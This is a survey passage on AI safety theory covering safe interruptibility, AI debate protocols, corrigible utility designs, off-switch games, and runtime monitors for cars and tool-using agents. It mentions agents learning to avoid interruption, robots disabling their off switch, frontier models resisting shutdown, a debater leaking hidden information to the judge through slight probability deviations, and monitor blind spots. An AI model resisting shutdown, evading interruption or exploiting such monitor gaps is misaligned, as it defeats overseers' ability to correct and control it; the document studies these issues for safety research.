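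Their remedy is to override the robot's action, for example by making it walk back in. Whether this works depends on the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of the reward expected after each action in each state. When Q-learning updates its estimate for "go outside", it uses the value of the best available next action, which is carrying a box. Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually follows. If operators often force the robot back in, Sarsa's estimate falls and Q-learning's does not. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning it eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Sarsa is not, but it can be made so with a small change to its update, which then uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

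The result covers only interruptions that replace the agent's action. If a person picks the robot up, the table records that going outside led to no reward, so Q-learning too learns to avoid going outside. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) makes the same distinction between overriding an agent's action and holding the agent in place.

The theorem also assumes finitely many states, each reachable from every other, so the agent can never do irreversible damage. The agent has to try every action in every state infinitely often. Constant interruptions could prevent this, so it ignores some of them. Orseau and Armstrong prove that one sufficient schedule is to ignore the button at step t with probability c/log t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the probability is still 7% after a million steps and takes about 10⁴³ steps to fall to 1%. With a smaller c, the agent ignores fewer interruptions but explores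 more slowly. Another schedule depends on how often the agent has visited a state, and its probability falls to 1% after 10,000 visits.

The guarantee holds only in the limit, so it does not bound how strongly an agent avoids interruptions after a finite training run. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods can be made safely interruptible. Developers mostly use such methods to train language models by reinforcement learning.

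In a system with several agents, one agent can learn from another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He can brake at any time but does not dare to when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Using a safely interruptible algorithm in each car does not prevent this.

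El Mhamdi and colleagues use a weaker requirement, that interruptions must not affect what an agent learns from a given experience. Q-learning meets it if every agent sees all the others' actions. If each agent sees only its own, it treats the others' interrupted behaviour as normal. Deleting the affected experiences from the training data fixes this, but requires a signal whenever someone interrupts any of the agents. Even then, interruptions can influence which of several stable patterns the group settles into.

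### Debate between AIs

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AIs should debate a question in front of a human judge. Suppose one AI, Alice, gives a total for a million numbers, and the other, Bob, says it is wrong. Alice then states the sum of each half. If her total is wrong, either the two sums don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong too. Bob picks a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after at most 20 rounds the judge only has to check a single number.

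Irving and colleagues proved that under optimal play, a judge with polynomial computing time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with polynomial memory, even if it needs astronomical time. Optimal play means that Bob always knows which half to pick, however much computation that takes.

Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime because it has no divisor in a long range. Bob learns from a fast test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal a divisor, and finding one can take far longer. Alice keeps splitting the range, and Bob has to guess which half contains a divisor. After about a thousand rounds, the judge checks the one remaining candidate, finds that it does not divide the number, and rules for Alice.

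In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the problem of obfuscated arguments. In their tests of debate with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They fixed several other weaknesses but had no fix for this one. Rejecting all long arguments would not help, because honest arguments can be long too.

#### Repairs with bounded computation

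In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a protocol in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes its steps. Alice works through a computation that may include questions to human judges. At each step she states the probability that the answer is yes, and Bob may challenge one of these probabilities. The verifier then samples only the disputed step. If Alice's claim is true, she can win with probability at least 2/3, whatever Bob does.

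The number of samples does not grow with the length of the computation, but it depends on K, which limits how much small errors in the human answers can change the final result. For K = 1, the printed formula requires more than 19 million independent samples of the disputed step, each of them a human judgement if the step is a question to a person. The constants come from a worst-case proof, so a practical version might need far fewer samples.

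Alice must also be able to write out the whole computation in steps that a human can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out computation can be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters then have to split the problem and explore only part of it, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses this. Bob now estimates how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, instead of having to find the error. Alice's argument must be stable, which roughly means that small errors in these estimates do not change the conclusion. The argument about divisors is not stable, because Bob can consider each small range almost certainly free of divisors, yet a divisor in just one of them makes the number composite.

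Alice can always win if she is honest and has a stable argument. If she is dishonest, an honest Bob wins on average, using about as much computation as she does. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even when their conclusions are true. This is the safer mistake for an overseer to make, but it means the protocol can establish a truth only if Alice can find a stable argument for it.

Holland and colleagues point out that a debate can be unsafe even when its verdict is correct. Alice can report probabilities that are slightly off but still accurate enough to win, and use the differences to send the judge information about something else. In their model, the amount of information sent this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This resembles the refinement paradox, in which a program leaks a secret through choices that its specification leaves open. Holland and colleagues propose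 checking for persistent deviations over several rounds, which limits this strategy but does not keep everything else in the debate confidential.

### An agent rewarded for deferring

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) rewards the agent directly for deferring, so that deference no longer depends on what the agent believes about the person. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five scores, in order of decreasing weight: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The gaps between the weights are large enough that success at the task never makes up for acting without approval, lying, or causing irreversible effects.

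For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, never lies and minimizes irreversible effects, no matter how little the overseer knows or how badly they judge. In the file-deletion game without messages, an agent with this policy would always ask and accept a payoff of 1 instead of 1.75. The agent can still do harm after asking. In one of Nayebi's examples, the action is worth −2 and the overseer approves everything, so the agent receives permission and takes the harmful action.

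The result follows fairly directly from the utility function, which gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or shutting down, with the largest weight of all. The difficult part is to train an agent that really has this utility function. Nayebi therefore extends the theorem to learned scores and several steps, but this version is much weaker than the abstract suggests:

- The abstract assumes a small mean-squared error, but the theorem needs a small error on every possible history. A small average can hide a large error on a rare history, and an agent that maximises its learned scores may seek that history out.
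- The agent can hardly look ahead, because the discount factor γ must be very small. One of the theorem's safety margins is smaller than the fourth weight, w, and must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. That sum is more than 4w, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1, and γ below 1/9. Nayebi's appendix allows values up to 1/3, because it raises this weight without also raising the three that must stay above it. Agents that plan ahead typically use values above 0.9. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but does not prove that the margins survive this.
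- The bound on the probability of failure grows very quickly with the number of steps. With γ = 0.05, ten steps multiply the error by about 539 billion.
- The multi-step guarantee of net benefit requires the task utility at every safe step to be at least B, the highest possible value. It must therefore equal B, and the formula then allows no error at all, so this guarantee covers no agent with imperfectly learned scores.

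The single-step version does allow some error and still guarantees a benefit, provided the overseer stops harmful actions.

Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break these rules. This does not rule out a proof about one particular agent.

### How conditions get lost

Most of these theorems state their conditions clearly. In the abstract of *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) says that the proof covers "non-hostile universes" and warns that strong enough forces in hostile ones could break the safety features. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it could escape a test environment, it would press its own off button there. The paper's informal theorem rests on four assumptions, which the paper calls "rather strong": developers anticipate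 every dangerous capability, capabilities do not jump suddenly, the AI correctly pursues its goal, and people stop building stronger systems after the warning.

Other people's summaries of the results tend to omit the conditions. According to El Mhamdi and colleagues, newspapers described safe interruptibility as "Google's big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. They reply that installing a stop button is easy, and the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it. The theorem assumes that the override works, so it offers no guarantee for a robot whose brakes have failed.

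People often take the off-switch result to mean that uncertain AI systems let humans switch them off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is fallible, uncertainty is necessary for this but not sufficient. In the example with ±10, a robot that sees a 40% chance that its action is worth −10 still disables its switch if the person is wrong half the time, because deferring is then worth 1 and acting is worth 2. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that uncertainty is necessary but conjectures that AI agents usually treat their goals as settled, in which case the theorem gives them no reason to defer.

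A study by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), found that unfinished tasks led some frontier models to resist shutdown. This does not contradict the off-switch theorem, because nobody has shown that those models share their users' goals or have accurate beliefs about those goals. Applying the theorem to such a model requires showing both, measuring how often its overseers misjudge its proposals, and comparing that rate with the probability the model assigns to a proposal being harmful.

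## Watching the assumptions while the system runs

Nobody can test a car on every road where it will have to brake, but the car can measure how quickly it slows down whenever it brakes and compare the result with what its safety proof assumed. The safety guarantee then holds only while every step the car takes is consistent with the model, and a fallback takes over at the first step that is not.

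### ModelPlex

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive such checks automatically from proofs in differential dynamic logic, the language of the highway proofs. The proof covers a model α that describes one control decision and the motion that follows it. It shows that α never leaves the safe states, however often it repeats. To carry this over, an engineer would have to prove that the real system refines the model, but nobody has a complete description of the real system. ModelPlex instead checks each step of the actual run:

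1. Write the formula "some run of α leads from the previous measured state to the current one".
2. Use a theorem prover to turn this formula into plain arithmetic on the measured values. The result may be stricter than the original formula, but never looser.
3. Evaluate the arithmetic after every step.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every step passes, the current state is safe. Each passing step extends a run of the model, and all the model's runs are safe.

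Monitoring the safety condition itself would be simpler, but it would detect a violation only after it had happened, for example after a water tank had overflowed. Monitoring the invariant used in the proof is not enough either, because once the invariant fails, the proof no longer shows that the controller can recover.

ModelPlex produces three monitors. The controller monitor checks each decision before it takes effect and replaces a forbidden one with an action the engineer has proved safe. The model monitor checks afterwards whether the physical result matched the model. The prediction monitor checks in advance whether a deviation of limited size could make the system unsafe before the next decision. Without a limit on the deviation, no monitor can guarantee safety, because anything could happen between two measurements.

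### A monitor for a braking car

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe AI for CPS*, write out the monitors for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. At least every T seconds, the controller either accelerates at a rate A or brakes at a rate B. A disturbance d, such as a slope, adds between −D and D to the acceleration and stays constant until the next decision. (They allow different upper and lower limits.) If the car is at p with speed v and the obstacle is at o, braking is enough when

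o − p > v²/(2(B − D)).

The controller may accelerate only if the car could still stop after T seconds of acceleration:

o − p > vT + ½(A + D)T² + (v + (A + D)T)²/(2(B − D)).

Suppose v is 10 metres per second, T is 1 second, and A, B and D are 2, 5 and 1 metres per second squared. The car then needs 12.5 metres to brake safely, and it may accelerate only if it has more than 32.6 metres.

The model monitor compares two measurements taken t seconds apart. The car cannot measure d directly, so the monitor has to test whether any permitted d explains the change. Let a be the chosen acceleration, either A or −B, and let p⁺ and v⁺ be the new position and speed. Eliminating d gives the conditions

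0 ≤ t ≤ T and v⁺ ≥ 0,

(a − D)t ≤ v⁺ − v ≤ (a + D)t,

p⁺ − p = ½(v + v⁺)t.

The obstacle must also stay where it was. After one second of braking from 10 metres per second, the car should be travelling at 4 to 6 metres per second. If an icy road leaves it at 7, the check fails.

### One environment model for the proof and the monitor

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, use a single description of the environment for both the proof and the monitor, so the monitor checks the same assumptions that the proof relies on. They tested this on a cruise-control program. Checking it against every combination of four inputs, such as "the driver brakes" and "it is safe to accelerate", explored 949 states and took about 19 minutes. Assuming that drivers accelerate only when it is safe and never press both pedals at once reduced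 this to 355 states and less than five minutes.

Next, they changed the program so that the driver could always override it. The new version met its requirement only if the assumptions about drivers held. In a motorway simulation, accelerating in unsafe conditions could cause a crash. The monitor only logged the violated assumption as the car accelerated, so it did not prevent the crash. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using such logs to correct the model during testing, and handing control to a person or a fail-safe system after deployment. In this case, the slower check without assumptions would also have exposed the problem, since the new version fails it.

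An engineer can also derive the assumption to monitor from the safety proof. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) computes the weakest assumption about a neural network's outputs under which the rest of the system stays safe, and monitors that assumption at run time. The monitor therefore doesn't flag errors that the rest of the system can tolerate.

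### Detecting wrong probabilities

Observing a single step can refute a model that forbids that step, but rarely a model that only makes it unlikely. Offline validation, like that of Peper and colleagues for camera-guided systems, compares a probabilistic model with a batch of new data. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) test the model continuously while the system runs.

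The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each next state. It may place only bets whose expected payoff per unit staked is at most 1 under every distribution the model allows. It raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. If the model is right, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, however long the system runs.

In their example, an agent moves left or right along a line, and the model gives each intended move a 65% to 85% chance of success. A bet that multiplies the stake by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure is fair, because its expected multiplier is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. If wind raises the success rate of rightward moves to 95%, the bet typically reaches 20 times the original stake after about 67 such moves. The same wind lowers the success rate of leftward moves to 55%. The two rates average 75%, the middle of the model's range, so a monitor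 that only counts successes could miss the wind.

Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitor on 925 combinations of environment, model and error. False alarms stayed below 5% wherever the model was right. The monitor missed 5.0% of the runs in which an ideal monitor, given the true probabilities, raised an alarm. A monitor that scores the model's predictions, the approach of *Alignment Monitoring* (2025), missed 15.8% of those runs, and one that estimates each state's transitions separately missed 21.5%. In the wind tests, Kurečka's monitor raised an alarm in nearly twice as many runs when it could use the agent's position.

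### When a monitor helps

A system can monitor an assumption only if it can measure the quantity the assumption is about. The car in the example learns how well its brakes work only by braking, so it may drive onto ice without failing a check. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that some verified properties cannot be monitored. For instance, no single run can show that an operator could always have stopped a robot.

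Perception monitors have similar gaps. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that caught 29 of 31 cases in which a driving system's neural network failed without any internal warning. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 79%. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, which puts the false-alarm rate below 3.6% with 95% confidence. In one case, it raised an alarm because a nearby pedestrian disappeared from the network's output without leaving the area, but such tracking cannot reveal a pedestrian the network never detected.

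A monitor can also give a false all-clear when evidence is missing. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) studies a group of machines when messages are lost or a machine is jammed. Monitors that each watched only one machine gave a false all-clear in all nine incidents, and a central monitor that used whatever evidence arrived did so in three. The paper's own protocol checks for gaps in the message sequence, uses a clock to detect silence, and answers "unknown" when evidence is missing. It gave this answer in 26 of 69 verdicts even when sending all its evidence, and its verdicts lagged by an average of 4.3 time steps.

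*A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) assigns probabilities to missing events instead. In its example, a Mars rover misses a message that had a 90% chance of being a routine ping and a 3% chance of being an order to stop. A rover that always assumed a ping would usually be right, but it would be wrong every time the lost message was an order to stop.

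The warning also has to come early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose the car starts braking 13 metres from the obstacle, which the controller monitor permits, but ice limits its braking to 3 metres per second squared. The model monitor raises the alarm after one second. By then the car has 4.5 metres left and needs 8.2, so it hits the obstacle at about 4.7 metres per second. Faster computation would not have helped. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) run their checks in under 16 milliseconds per step, well within the 100-millisecond control interval, but still warn that a fallback may react too late when the system is already near the edge of its safe region. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying a signal, an update rate, a threshold and a response deadline for each monitored assumption.

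The fallback must be safe outside the model as well. Here the fallback is to brake, and the brakes are what failed. The distance the car needs when it starts braking depends on how long the fault lasts:

| Braking | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| As the model assumes | 12.5 m |
| Weak for one second, then as assumed | 14.6 m |
| Weak until the car stops | 16.7 m |

A prediction monitor that allows for weak brakes would require 14.6 metres, because its theorem covers only the time until the next decision. If the fault may last, the engineer has to prove that the fallback is safe with weak brakes throughout, and keep 16.7 metres.

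Some systems have no proved fallback. Fulton and Platzer describe a learning algorithm that restricts an agent to proved actions while the model monitor passes, but allows any action once it fails. A refined version rewards the agent for returning to behaviour that fits the model. This worked quickly in experiments but has no guarantee. Prebet and colleagues found that their highway simulator differed so much from the proved model that the full check would have removed the restrictions in most states. They therefore checked only whether the car was still within the proof's invariant. This keeps the restrictions in place more often, but it cannot detect that the model's physics is wrong until the car has left the invariant. Mitsch and Platzer had rejected such a monitor for this reason.

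Both the proof and the monitor have to allow for sensor error. If each speed reading can be off by 0.2 metres per second, a measured change in speed can be off by 0.4. To avoid false alarms, the engineer could widen the accepted range by 0.4 at each end. But a car that slowed by only 3.2 metres per second in one second could then pass the check. Stopping from 10 metres per second at that rate takes 15.6 metres, and the original proof allows for only 12.5. Mitsch and Platzer avoid this by adding sensor error and clock drift to the model before proving it safe. They also use interval arithmetic, so that rounding can cause a false alarm but cannot make the monitor miss a violation.

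The monitor is also a program and can have bugs. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) therefore generates verified executables for the controller and its monitors, and reports tests of these executables on robot hardware.

### AI agents and failures outside the model

*AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) applies these ideas to an AI agent that acts through software tools. A harness receives each action the agent proposes and can accept, change, delay or block it. The guarantee assumes that the proposals, the harness's observations, its available interventions and the tools' effects all stay within stated limits. If these assumptions hold throughout a run, it follows by induction over the steps that the system stays within its acceptable states.

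If the chance of an assumption failing at step t is at most ε_t, whatever has happened before, then the chance of leaving the acceptable states within H steps is at most

ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_(H−1).

The failures need not be independent. Small chances of failure add up over a long run, as errors in a model's probabilities do. Zhong and Zhu also say that each ε_t needs an outside justification, and that a frequency from one experiment is not enough.

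A failure mode missing from the model has no such limit. Suppose the harness's model of a database tool is correct except that it omits the email each update sends to the customer. This effect occurs on every update, so assigning unknown effects a probability of 0.0001 would not cover it. Zhong and Zhu call such an omission a specification failure, and the formula does not apply to it until someone adds the failure to the model with a justified probability. A monitor that does not observe outgoing email would also miss it.

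The harness also needs enough information to choose a safe response. Suppose it cannot distinguish between three situations. In the first, it can safely retry or wait; in the second, wait or switch tools; and in the third, retry or switch tools. Any two of these situations share a safe response, but no response is safe in all three.

Zhong and Zhu tested four versions of a harness for an agent that updates records, with 450 episodes for each. In 428 of these, the agent's proposals stayed within the assumed limits. No version broke the safety rules in those episodes, but they differed in how many tasks they completed:

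| Harness | Completed | Confirmed as complete |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 428 | 428 |
| Cannot see which database is authoritative | 0 | 0 |
| Cannot always use the required database | 410 | 410 |
| Cannot check whether an update took effect | 410 | not possible |

The harness that could not identify the right database stayed safe by never making an update. The guarantee does not cover the other 22 episodes, about 5% of the total, in which the agent proposed something outside the assumed limits. Under Zhong and Zhu's rule, an engineer cannot use that 5% as the failure probability for a different language model or set of tasks.
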